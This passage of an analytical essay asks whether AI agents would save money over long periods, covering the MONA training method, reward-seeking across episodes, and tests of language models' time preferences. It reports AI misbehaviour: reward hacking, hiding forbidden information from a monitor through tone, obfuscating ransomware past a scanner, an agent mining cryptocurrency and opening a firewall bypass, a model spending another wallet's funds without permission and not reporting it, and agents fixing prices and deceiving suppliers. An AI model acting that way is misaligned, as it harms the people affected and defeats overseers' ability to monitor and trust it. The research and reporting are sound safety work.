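Carlsmith doubts that every long-term project needs an AI with a long-term goal. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, and doesn't know how. An AI that aims only for the immediate reward for each suggestion could help, if the person can recognise a good next step when the AI proposes one. The suggestions would add up to a year-long plan, even though the AI wasn't aiming for the billion dollars. Carlsmith thinks much AI safety research could work this way, since people can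 check experiments and pieces of code over fairly short periods.

This is a strong objection to the claim that useful long-term work requires far-sighted AI, but it depends on good supervision. Carlsmith grants that some tasks may be too hard for people to check, and that someone could turn a powerful short-sighted system into a far-sighted one fairly easily. Training directly for the distant outcome may also be more competitive, and he thinks people might well do it even where they don't need to. In *Scheming AIs*, he puts the probability at about 25 per cent that training on varied, long tasks with standard methods would produce an AI that behaves well in substantial part to gain power later. He assumes the AI plans towards goals, understands its training and is somewhat more capable than people. He suggests training on shorter tasks as a fairly simple way to reduce the risk.

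### Limiting how far ahead training rewards planning

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested a method that keeps the episode short even when the task is long. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues describe it in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The discount factor in training is effectively 0, so an action earns no credit for later rewards. Instead, an overseer adds a score for how useful the action seems for the rest of the task:

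credit = reward now + overseer's approval

The AI can still learn to take steps that help later, but only if the overseer can see why they would. The researchers prove, for an idealised model of the two methods, that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of its future situations and rewards, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only its current ones.

In one of the three settings used to compare the methods, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. Its scores rose, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the model got lower scores in training but wrote better programs. The pattern held for both methods across ten runs.

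In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers designed the data so that cash flow indicated the right decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality always did. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model avoided the penalty by conveying nationality through its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures, then rejected the English one. The MONA model did about as well as a model can without using nationality. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary model's performance collapsed and the MONA model's stayed the same.

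Both of these tasks had only two steps, so the researchers used a simple grid game to study longer plans. An agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points for every move. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can push another box in front of the camera and then score twice. For example, an honest solution that takes 8 moves earns 0.92 points, while a cheat that takes 25 moves earns 1.75. Ordinary training passes some of the credit for the second box back to the move that blocked the camera. With MONA, that move loses 0.01 points and earns no approval to offset the loss.

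Cheating became more likely as the researchers gradually lengthened the agent's planning span. When they made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer span to do the task well, though some spans still gave good results without cheating.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for a version of this game with a neural network, taken from the original team's released data rather than a new run. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of games and did what the designers intended in 7.7 per cent. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. In Heath's own small trials, a learned model replaced the perfect overseer. The best version also never cheated, but it completed the task as intended in only 11.9 per cent of games, so it may have avoided cheating partly because it could hardly do anything. It was trained for 1,536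 steps, against about a million in the original work.

The method also depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the results when a second, unchanging copy of the model finished the job. The first model soon learned to pass nationality to the copy through the tone of its summary. Similarly, if an owner based approval of a shop AI's decisions on the profit that eventually followed, the AI would again have a reason to do whatever raised profits, including things the owner would have refused to approve in advance.

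*MONA* describes a hypothetical agent that learns to earn money with a computer and discovers that it can send out ransomware. A basic scanner catches the malicious code. If the developers include the scanner's result in the reward, an ordinary agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn to do this, because the compressed version would seem no better to the overseer. But MONA can't stop an agent from sending ransomware in a single step if that step earns a high reward.

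MONA also limits only the pressure from training. The researchers note that an AI might still carry out long schemes because of a character it picked up elsewhere in its development. So MONA would do little about a distant goal that arose by accident, though it should reduce the practice in long-range scheming that Carlsmith worries about. Under MONA, an AI can learn only plans an overseer would approve of, so it will miss brilliant plans that look like mistakes, such as a famous move by the program AlphaGo that baffled expert Go players. The researchers don't recommend the method for today's systems.

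Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because of that drawback. He argues that when reward depends only on outward behaviour and results, powerful AIs will eventually want to copy themselves secretly onto the internet and have the copies collect money and power. An AI that wanted to write a great scientific paper could use a copy to hire ghostwriters and buy computing power. He concedes that the argument isn't airtight, because reinforcement learning doesn't find every strategy that would work. The copy must also be able to help before the task ends, and one that takes three months to earn its first $100,000 can't help with a paper due tonight. Byrnes accepts that current training resembles MONA in some respects and that this limits long-term power-seeking, but he warns that developers might give up those features in future, accepting less safety to make AI more capable.

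### Reward now or reward across episodes

An AI that wants reward might want it only for the current episode, or for every copy that shares its weights. In 2026, the AI safety researchers Anders Cairns Woodruff and Alex Mallen considered which is more likely. An AI that wanted reward for all its copies would be close to a schemer, since it could have reason to help those copies, conceal its motives and prepare for a takeover.

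They think an AI might well start out wanting reward for all its copies. The texts that language models learn from usually refer to an AI by a single name, as if it were one individual, and developers train models to have a consistent character. When such a model first learns to seek reward, "my reward" may therefore mean the reward of everything that goes by its name. The evidence so far is thin. In one experiment, researchers produced a model that cheated in training and asked it to write instructions for a program to detect cheating. The instructions were bad, even though the program would not judge that episode. This is consistent with wanting to protect other copies, but it is a single case in a model built to misbehave.

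Training would work against the wider goal if episodes affected one another. Some developers ask a model to report honestly, in a separate episode, what it did in an earlier one. An AI that cared about all its copies might hide that it had cheated, so that developers wouldn't prevent cheating in future, and it would then score lower for dishonesty. If several copies worked on one program and developers scored each on its own part, a copy that stopped to help the others would also score lower. Woodruff and Mallen say that current training seems to lack such pressures, but they expect copies to work together in training more often.

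An AI under this pressure could come to care only about the current episode, or it could keep its wider goal and learn to hide it. Woodruff and Mallen think its goal would change more easily than most schemers' goals, because it already wants reward and only has to change whose reward it cares about. It would also be constantly tempted to help its copies get reward, which would give it away, whereas an AI that wants paperclips has no chance of getting many during training and can simply wait. But an AI that seeks reward has already learned to think about how developers judge it, which would help it hide. AIs that hide well would also be more likely to pass developers' tests.

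Their estimates, for models that developers will release in the near future, cover only AIs of these three types:

| What the AI seeks | Credence | When it has to report its own earlier cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the current episode | 55% | Confesses, because honesty earns marks now |
| Reward across episodes, concealed | 25% | May confess to avoid developers changing its goal |
| Reward across episodes, not concealed | 20% | Covers up and loses marks |

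These estimates are tentative personal judgements, not results from a measurement or formal model, and they leave out AIs that don't seek reward at all. Woodruff and Mallen favour the first type mainly because they think near-future models will be bad at hiding their goals and will have a changeable sense of self. They also expect some interaction between episodes. If developers kept episodes completely separate, the third type should be more likely than the table suggests, because nothing in training would penalise it. The 25 per cent for concealed motives matches Carlsmith's figure by coincidence, since his estimate covers schemers with any goal and assumes more capable AIs.

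A goal that extends beyond the episode may still cover only a short period. Woodruff and Mallen mention the possibility of an AI that cares about all its copies but only in the near future. An AI that wanted high scores for a million copies this week would care a great deal about how developers assign scores, but would have no use for an investment that matures in ten years. Woodruff and Mallen's 45 per cent for the two wider types is therefore an upper limit on the share of these reward-seekers that would have a reason to accumulate wealth slowly, at least when they leave training.

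Goals may also change after training. Redwood Research describes how a single copy of an AI might acquire an ambitious goal by chance, or because somebody gives it an especially ambitious task. A reward-seeker in ordinary use might also notice that nobody is scoring it any more, wonder what to do instead and reach an unpredictable answer. The new goal could then spread to other copies through stored memories or shared notes. An AI that leaves itself notes during a long job would be more exposed to this than one that starts afresh with each conversation.

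It is hard to tell from an AI's behaviour which kind of goal it has. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as acting on a belief about what the grader rewards, and notes that a model may do so because it values approval or because approval protects some other aim. These motives can look identical until the AI believes its situation has changed, so researchers try to change its beliefs. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes doing this by training a model on invented documents or by writing the start of its reasoning for it. In the essay's example, the model "recalls" that OpenAI's leaders prefer single quotation marks and that the automatic grader prefers double ones, and the researchers see which it uses.

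The same technique might show whether a goal extends beyond the current episode. Researchers could write the start of the model's reasoning so that it "recalls" that a certain answer earns full marks on this exercise but leads developers to mark the next thousand more harshly. An AI that cares only about the current episode should give the answer, while one that cares about its other copies should hold back. But an AI that suspected a test might give the answer anyway to hide its concern for its other copies. The technique may also fail if the model doesn't put its real reasons into words.

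## Whether language models have stable time preferences

The growth calculation needs a discount rate for the AI. To measure one, researchers have used a test that economists give to people, a choice between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. If a model's answers are consistent, they imply a discount rate that could go into the formula, but if they change with the wording of the question, the model has no single rate, and calculations that assume one do not describe it.

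### Sooner or later

Suppose a model would take $1,000 now over $1,400 in a year, but not over $1,600. It is indifferent at some amount in between. If that amount is $1,500, the model gives a dollar in a year two-thirds of the weight of a dollar today. Repeating the comparison for delays of a month, a year and five years gives a set of weights called a discount curve.

Most of the calculations so far have used an exponential curve, in which the weight falls by the same proportion every year. People's answers usually fit a hyperbolic curve better. In that curve, the weight is 1 ÷ (1 + kt), where t is the delay and k sets how steep the curve is. The weight falls by a smaller proportion each year.

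An exponential discounter and a hyperbolic discounter with a k of 0.6 per year can both give an outcome a year away a weight of 0.625. If they can have $100 today or $150 in a year, both take the $100, because $150 × 0.625 is only $93.75. If the choice is instead between $100 in five years and $150 in six, the exponential agent still prefers the $100, because the extra year reduces the value by the same proportion as before. The hyperbolic agent values the $100 at $25 today and the $150 at about $33, so it plans to wait for the $150. But after five years, it will face the original choice and take the $100.

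The difference matters a great deal for saving. Suppose each agent has $10,000 that grows at 30 per cent a year:

| Time held | Money by then | Worth today to the exponential agent | Worth today to the hyperbolic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $13,500 | $8,400 | $8,400 |
| 2 years | $18,200 | $7,100 | $8,300 |
| 5 years | $44,800 | $4,300 | $11,200 |
| 10 years | $200,900 | $1,800 | $28,700 |

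The exponential agent should spend its money immediately. The hyperbolic agent should do the same if it can wait no longer than about four years, but if it can wait for ten, saving is worth nearly three times as much to it as spending. It may then never spend, because its discount curve restarts after those ten years, making another ten years of waiting look as attractive as the first. Whether a hyperbolic AI saves therefore depends heavily on how long it expects to last.

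A curve of this general shape can also be sensible. The AI that was unsure whether its removal risk was high or low would give an outcome one year away a weight of 0.52 and an outcome ten years away a weight of 0.18. With a constant risk, a weight of 0.52 at one year would fall to about 0.001 at ten. Unlike the agent that goes back on its plan to wait, this AI would have good reason to keep saving as the years passed.

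### Regular and irregular curves

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that the model valued as much as the $1,000. A hyperbolic curve closely fitted the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, while an exponential curve fitted them badly. Across several models, the hyperbolic curve tended to fit better for those that scored higher on a standard test of knowledge.

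Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that capable models put considerable weight on the future. But a discount curve can be hyperbolic and still fall steeply. With a k of 5 per year, a hyperbolic agent gives an outcome five years away a weight of 0.04, whereas an exponential agent with a discount rate of 5 per cent gives it 0.78. Hyperbolic discounting implies more patience only when both agents start with the same discount rate.

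The main analysis also excluded any model whose answers did not form a consistent curve. That is reasonable for comparing two curve shapes, since neither would fit random answers. But it means the trend towards hyperbolic curves covers only models that discount consistently, and it can't show how common such models are.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) also reports results for the irregular models. The researchers gave openly downloadable models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families choices such as $11 today or $25 in a week. From the answers, they estimated how likely each model was to wait, given the delay and the percentage gain. A model that discounts the future should require a larger gain for a longer wait. Most of the models, including several that reason at length before answering, did not. Qwen3-4B required a smaller gain for longer waits. Qwen3-8B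 was the clearest exception, but the gains it required changed when the researchers switched off its reasoning, and it hardly discounted short delays.

Qwen3-4B had trouble with time in particular, rather than with choices about money in general. With its reasoning switched on, its choices between a sure sum and a gamble almost exactly matched the ones that maximize average winnings.

The test would also have been poor at identifying a very patient model. In one set of questions, the smallest reward was about 17 per cent for waiting at most six weeks, so an AI with a discount rate of 5 per cent a year would always wait. Its answers would therefore show almost nothing about how its patience varied with the delay. This might explain some of the irregular results, but it does not easily explain a model that sometimes refuses to wait and then accepts a smaller reward for a longer wait.

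### The same model on different questions

GPT-4o looks much less orderly in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 12 models a list of eight choices between 20 cents in four weeks and a payment in one week, which fell by a cent each time from 20 cents to 13. The model had to give the number of the choice at which it would first prefer to wait. GPT-4o and a small Llama model gave scattered answers to the same question, and the researchers liken such models to random number generators. Grok 3 and Gemma 3 had the opposite problem, giving the same answer every time regardless of the situation the researchers described.

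Both findings about GPT-4o could be right. Mazeika and colleagues estimated each point on the curve from many separate answers, which can produce a smooth curve even if the individual answers are unreliable. Suppose a model prefers a later payment to $1,000 now 30 per cent of the time when the payment is $1,200, 50 per cent of the time when it is $1,500 and 70 per cent of the time when it is $2,000. The estimated switching point is $1,500, but on any one occasion the model might choose either option. An AI that decides only once whether to spend its savings acts on a single answer, which may differ from what its average answers suggest.

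The amounts and delays also differed. Mazeika and colleagues asked about $1,000 and delays of up to five years, while the list involved a few cents and three extra weeks. People tend to discount small sums more steeply than large ones, and models may do the same. The list also required a model to find its switching point across eight choices and report only its number, which is harder than choosing between two options.

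The list is too coarse to predict much about saving anyway. A rise from 19 cents to 20 in three weeks is a 5 per cent gain, or a growth rate of 89 per cent a year. AIs with discount rates of 5 and 50 per cent would therefore both switch at the second choice. Yet the growth calculation predicts that, at a 30 per cent return, the first would save for decades and the second would spend immediately.

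A model can also answer one kind of question consistently and fail on another that matters just as much for saving. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, on a choice between an investment that paid $20,000 in six months and one that paid $100,000 or more in ten years. When the prompt mentioned no deadline, the model's preference was the same whichever option came first. When the prompt set a deadline of between one and five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but the model still chose the ten-year investment 47 to 53 per cent of the time. It was choosing largely by the order in which the options appeared, and raising the larger payment to $500,000 made almost no difference.

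The researchers gave the same test to 29 other models. Only leading commercial ones, such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose an investment that could pay out by the deadline 95 to 100 per cent of the time. The smaller Claude models seem to have done this by following a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines. The test measures whether a model can take a deadline into account, not how patient it is, but saving for a purpose requires both. An AI that couldn't take deadlines into account might keep money long after it had stopped being useful, and an observer could mistake this error for patience.

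Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave the models a 27-question version of the sooner-or-later test that psychologists give to people. The models' k was below 0.005 per day, three to eight times lower than the figure of about 0.013 for a group of people. A payment of $100 in a year is worth about $17 today at the human k, between $39 and $63 at the models' k, and about $95 to an investor with a discount rate of 5 per cent. So these models were more patient than people but still too impatient to put money away for a year at 30 per cent. Reasoning step by step made a smaller model more biased towards the present but a larger one more patient.

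### Looking inside the network

A model might have a stable preference that its answers don't reliably reflect. Rios-Sialer and colleagues therefore looked for patience inside the network. A language model processes text in layers, and the activity in each layer can be recorded as a list of numbers. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell short-term from long-term thinking using only these numbers, and it was right 99 per cent of the time at layer 26.

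A classifier can pick up information that the model never uses, so the researchers also tested what caused the choice. They ran the model on two prompts with different time horizons, copied one component's activity from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed. Several methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, especially a component in layer 24 that passes information between words.

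This shows that the network represents how far ahead a choice looks, which is different from having a time horizon of its own. In the deadline test, the same model had the information but still chose by position. The researchers also found that these layers don't deal only with time, as they carry information about how reliable a chain of reasoning has been so far.

### Patience on instruction

If a model has no stable time preference, a prompt may be able to give it one. Mazyaki and colleagues told each of their 12 models to be future-oriented or present-oriented and compared the answers. They converted the points at which models switched between sooner and later rewards into discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95, so an instruction could change a model's factor by at most 0.33. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok 3 mini, which both reason before answering, came close to that maximum. GPT-4o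 moved in the opposite direction, discounting more steeply when told to be future-oriented.

The two responsive models also changed their answers depending on the role they were playing. They were more patient as a finance minister and less patient during a national disaster, and they gave future-oriented answers when told to act as an AI. None of the 12 models changed its answers based on whether it was playing someone in Iran, Europe or the United States.

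Rios-Sialer and colleagues made their model more or less patient by adding a pattern of numbers to its internal activity as it ran, without instructing it. The pattern came from the classifier that separated short-term from long-term thinking. At the best setting, the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one were about 3.4 times higher, and reversing the pattern made short-term answers more likely. Stronger settings made the model's writing worse. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, and it comes from a single small model.

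Instructions can affect a series of decisions as well as answers to a questionnaire. In an experiment in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), AI agents competed by setting prices. Agents told to use a discount factor of 0.95 settled on prices about 22 per cent above the competitive level, while agents told to use a factor of 0 settled at the competitive level.

Economic theory predicts a difference in this direction. Suppose two shops each make $10 a day as long as both keep their prices high. If one undercuts the other, it makes $18 that day, but the other cuts its prices too and both make $5 a day from then on. With a discount factor of 0.95 per day, keeping prices high is worth $10 ÷ 0.05 = $200, while undercutting is worth $18 today plus $95 for all later days, or $113. With a factor of 0, only today counts, so the shop undercuts. Undercutting is worth more whenever the factor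 is below about 0.62.

The experiment shows that an instruction about patience can change what agents do in the way theory predicts. It does not show that a model has any patience of its own, because the experimenters told the agents how patient to be. The agents also may not have calculated the value of future profits. Business writing often links a long view with avoiding price wars, and a model could have followed that association instead.

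A number worked here, although ten of Mazyaki and colleagues' 12 models hardly responded to being told to think of the future, or responded the wrong way. This may be because a number is more precise, or because agents that set prices repeatedly can learn from the results, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say which mattered. Either way, an owner could make an AI behave patiently even if training had not given it a distant goal. Telling an agent to value next year's profits at 95 per cent of this year's, for example, gives it a reason to reinvest. The instruction could also be a mistake or come from somebody with bad intentions.

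### Copying human answers

Language models learn from human writing, including research on how people discount the future, so a model could produce a hyperbolic curve by imitating people, without any preference about when it gets money. Mazyaki and colleagues asked their models to explain their answers, and several described doing this. DeepSeek, which had switched at 14 cents, replied that it had no use for money, mentioned the theory of hyperbolic discounting and said it had picked an answer typical of people. When asked the same question again, it switched at 16 cents and explained that both answers were within the usual human range.

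Switching at 14 cents implies a discount rate of about 500 to 620 per cent a year, while switching at 16 cents implies about 280 to 390 per cent. Gemini switched at 15 cents and justified this as a 33 per cent return for waiting three weeks. An AI that really insisted on returns like these would hardly ever invest. Of the growth rates in the earlier data-centre table, only doubling every week would be high enough.

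A model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence, because the explanation may be as imitative as the answer. Some results also don't resemble human behavior. The models in the 27-question test were several times more patient than people, and most of those that Tak and colleagues tested lacked the basic human pattern of wanting more for a longer wait. Sadness makes people more impatient, but making the models act sad did not reliably make them more impatient. Imitation therefore explains the hyperbolic shape better than it explains the level of patience or the irregular results.

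A model that manages money by doing what a person in its position would probably do will save like a person, whether or not it cares about the outcome. How it saves would then depend on whom it imitates. The same model might save for thirty years when playing a retired shopkeeper and spend the money within a day when playing a gambler. Imitation might also make different models alike. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of more capable models are more similar to one another, and suggest that this is because their training data overlaps. If the same is true of patience, developers could replace one model with another and get much the same attitude to saving.

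### Hypothetical money

None of the models in the sooner-or-later tests received the money, and at least one took this into account. Tak and colleagues reprint Qwen3-4B's reasoning about a choice between $20 and $30. The model noted that an AI can't receive money, wondered whether the question was a trick, and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent". Its final answer was the $30. The mismatch matters little for such a simple choice, but it shows that a model's answer may not follow from its reasoning.

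A model may also answer on behalf of somebody else. Chatbots spend much of their time advising users, so they can easily interpret "Which would you prefer?" as a question about what a sensible person should do. A model that recommends waiting a year for a larger payment may be giving sound financial advice, which is little evidence of its own patience.

There is some evidence that models' stated preferences carry over to other answers. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes and used these choices to work out how highly each model ranked them. They then asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time, which is more than one would expect if the rankings were meaningless. But the questions were hypothetical, none involved waiting, and the models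 often chose something else.

Using real money would not entirely solve the problem, because choices about money also depend on what the money can earn. Suppose the Esperantist AI, which cares about the world in twenty years as much as about today, can invest at 30 per cent a year. Offered $1,000 now or $1,200 in a year, it should take the $1,000 and invest it, since it would have more than $1,200 by the end of the year. An economist who didn't know about the investment would conclude that the AI was impatient. Conversely, an AI with a deadline at five o'clock today might look patient because it treats the question as an exercise and chooses the $1,200.

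A better test would measure what an agent gives up to have money later. Researchers could give it a budget for a job, let it set some of the money aside even though this would make it do the job less well, and check whether it came back for the money after the job ended. If an agent did this repeatedly, without being told to save or given a role in which people usually save, that would be much stronger evidence of patience than its answer to a question about 20 cents.

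## What AI agents have done when money was within reach

An AI's answers to a questionnaire about imaginary dollars are only limited evidence of what it would do with real ones. Agents have also had chances to get money, or things worth money, during training, in simulated businesses and in real shops. Whether they were acquiring money quickly or accumulating it slowly depends on what they wanted it for, how long they held it and whether they kept any after the task. Whether they told anyone also matters.

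### Computing power diverted to mining

ROME is a coding agent built by a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. In *Let It Flow* (2025), the team reports that during training the agent diverted some of the training processors to mining cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations that the currency's network rewards with coins. It also opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let somebody bypass the firewall.

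Alibaba Cloud's firewall alerted the developers one morning to a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. They first suspected a badly configured network or an intruder, but the violations recurred across several training runs. When they compared the times of the alerts with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the steps that produced the traffic itself. It had not been told to mine and did not need to mine to complete its tasks.

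This evidence links the traffic to the agent fairly well, but it doesn't show why the agent mined. The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training without saying what the mining was for. Mining would have been a poor way to get money quickly. *Let It Flow* notes that the stage of training in which an agent acts may last hundreds of seconds. If eight processors each earned $1 a day, ten minutes of mining would bring in about six cents. Mining suits slow accumulation better, since the program can run for months, but the agent would then need a way to reach the coins later. The team does not state how much the mining earned, how long it lasted or who received the coins.

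Knowing who received the money would help most in choosing between explanations. If the agent had set up an account and kept a record of how to use it, this would be the closest of these cases to slow accumulation. If the account came from a mining guide, the agent was probably repeating something it had learned. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* raises the possibility that ROME's training data covered mining, and the developers used material from programming forums and more than 20,000 code repositories. If the account belonged to an outsider or an employee, that person might have planted instructions in something the agent read. The developers' comparison of times can't rule this out, because the agent would have run the code whether or not someone had planted instructions.

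The team doesn't report that mining raised the agent's score, although Live Science also describes mining as a way for the agent to get a high reward. The violations recurred with no clear pattern over time, whereas training should have made a rewarded behaviour more common. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), neither Alibaba nor the research team immediately responded to questions. The developers tightened their restrictions and added training examples in which an agent avoids unsafe actions.

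### A fee paid from someone else's account

OpenAI disclosed a smaller but better documented case in October 2026. On 26 June, an internal research model from its GPT-5.6 Sol family was updating a cryptocurrency trading prototype as part of a training task. The model had to publish some programs on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum network, which charges a fee in a test currency with no market value. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not given the model any of this currency or permission to spend from accounts it might find.

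The model first tried to get free test currency. When that failed, it searched 362 accounts that it could open using publicly known information, found one with enough money and used it to pay the fee. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* adds that the model did not move any currency to another account. OpenAI blacked out the amount in its report, and nobody has publicly identified the account's owner, according to The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet*.

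The model quickly got money for its assigned task and spent it immediately. It had access to the whole balance but took only the fee. This isn't evidence against a wish to accumulate, because test currency is useless outside the practice network, so even a model that wanted to save would have had no reason to take the rest.

The model's recorded reasoning shows that it considered whether using the account was ethical. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* reports that the model decided the money was "abandoned" and "valueless". OpenAI concluded that the model had put its own judgement about harm in place of the owner's permission. The same steps on the main Ethereum network would have taken real money. But the model could not then have reasoned that the money was valueless, so the case doesn't establish that it would have gone ahead.

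The model reported that the task was finished but didn't mention the account. Engadget describes this as hiding what it had done, but the passage it quotes from OpenAI's report states only that the model "did not disclose" it. A reward-seeker might leave out the payment to protect its score, and a schemer might do so to avoid retraining. A model with neither motive might have summarised the finished work and left out the steps. The omission alone doesn't favour any of these explanations.

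OpenAI discovered the payment on 25 September, 91 days after it happened, after expanding its monitoring. It had a record of the model's reasoning throughout that time. In September it had also disclosed six other cases of misaligned behaviour. In one, a model used an exposed access key without permission and then made up the figures it couldn't retrieve. According to The Paypers, OpenAI warned that these disclosures are not meant to indicate how often such behaviour occurs.

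### A simulated year of running a vending machine

Some agents have accumulated money over longer periods because people asked them to. Andon Labs, a start-up that puts AI agents in charge of businesses, tests agents with a simulation called Vending-Bench 2. The agent's assigned goal is to make a profit running a vending machine business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers who may be dishonest, and deals with failed deliveries and refund requests. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives the score as the agent's balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

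In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led the rankings with an average balance of $11,181.87 after starting with $500, according to the technology site TechFeed. That is a 22-fold increase, which would take more than ten years at a return of 30 per cent a year.

A high balance does not show that the agent is patient. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or 8 to 16 per simulated day, and the agent doesn't have to wait through the time in between. Snacks usually sell within days or weeks, so reinvesting the takings pays off soon. An agent that looked only a few weeks ahead could do nearly as well as one that planned for the whole year, as with the shop's AI whose owner scored it every midnight.

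The last weeks of a run would provide more evidence about an agent's goals. An agent that cared only about its final balance would stop ordering snacks that it couldn't sell in time, while one that wanted the business to last would keep the machine stocked. But an agent that kept ordering might have forgotten the deadline.

Agents have also behaved badly while pursuing profit as instructed. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximise its bank balance, coordinated prices with rivals, took advantage of desperate buyers and deceived suppliers and customers. Blockchain.News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Breakthrough* (2026) takes some of this from a social media post, but Andon Labs later gave a similar account. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes deceptive and power-seeking behaviour by Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview as they tried to win. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices,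 though less than the earlier models, and Andon Labs found none of their deception or power-seeking. Opus 4.8 also earned much less. Claude Fable 5 moved back towards the earlier models' conduct, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of the test, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Opus 5 invented competing quotes when negotiating with suppliers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it also broke 11 truces with its competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It recognised that fixing prices might break the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements.

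A fixed end date can make it sensible for even a patient agent to break a truce, so breaking one isn't necessarily a sign of impatience. Suppose, as before, that each shop makes $10 a day while prices stay high, and that a shop that undercuts makes $18 that day and $5 a day afterwards. With three days left, a shop earns $30 by keeping the truce and $28 by breaking it. With two days left, it earns $20 by keeping the truce and $23 by breaking it. An agent that expects its rival to undercut at that point may want to undercut a day earlier, and the rival may reason the same way.

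Some of the bad behaviour brought in little money. In one Arena run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money by ignoring refund emails because there was no clear penalty. Over six runs it paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. The difference was about $108 a run, or 1.5 per cent of the roughly $7,000 that Opus 5 held at the end of a round on 24 July. GPT-5.6 Sol won that round with about $7,400. So the drop in Opus 4.8's earnings doesn't mean that honest agents must earn less.

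None of this shows that the models wanted money for themselves, because their instructions were to get as much as they could. Andon Labs argues that models misbehave when their training environment rewards it and then find ways to justify this to themselves. The OpenAI model's remarks about abandoned money could be an example, although a model's written reasons may not be what caused its behaviour.

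### Real shops

Agents have done much worse with real businesses. Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude in charge of a vending machine at Anthropic's office, and Radio Royal describes the experiment as a failure because Claude made so many things up. In another trial, at the *Wall Street Journal*, one agent ran a kiosk and a second acted as chief executive. The business started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism, which blames these purchases for its financial ruin. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the newspaper's reporters also got the machine to give away all its stock.

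The giveaway matters for slow accumulation because an AI has to keep its money as well as earn it. An agent that strangers can talk out of its property has a high removal risk, since it can lose what it holds even if its developer never shuts it down. It would face fewer such conversations if it held shares in a fund than if it ran a shop.

The longest of these trials is a shop in San Francisco that opened on 1 April 2026. Andon Labs gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude models, $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to open a store and make a profit. Luna chooses the stock, sets prices, hires staff and handles the banking. After about five months, just over $60,000 remained, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000, and running the AI had cost about as much. Rent is $7,500 a month, so five months would come to $37,500, nearly twice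 the revenue. Luna charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

If Luna had put the $100,000 in a fund earning 5 per cent a year, it would have had about $102,000 after five months. Luna had to run a store, so it couldn't do this under its instructions, but the comparison fits the earlier point that buying a fund takes much less ability than running a business.

### Saving for an aim of its own

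The cases differ in how much their records reveal about what happened to the money:

| Case | What the agent got | Purpose | Time span | Kept after the task? | Did the agent report it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Computing power and possibly coins | Unknown | Several training runs, length not given | Unknown | A firewall alerted the developers |
| OpenAI model | A network fee in test currency | Assigned task | One task | No | No |
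| Vending-Bench 2 | Simulated profit | Assigned goal | One simulated year | No, the money exists only in the simulation | The balance is its score |
| San Francisco shop | About $20,000 in revenue | Assigned goal | Five months, still running | The shop is still using it | Andon Labs can monitor it |

None of these cases provides evidence that an agent set money aside for an aim of its own. The possibility remains open only for ROME, because nobody has said where the coins went. The OpenAI model spent what it took, and the shopkeepers were carrying out their instructions.

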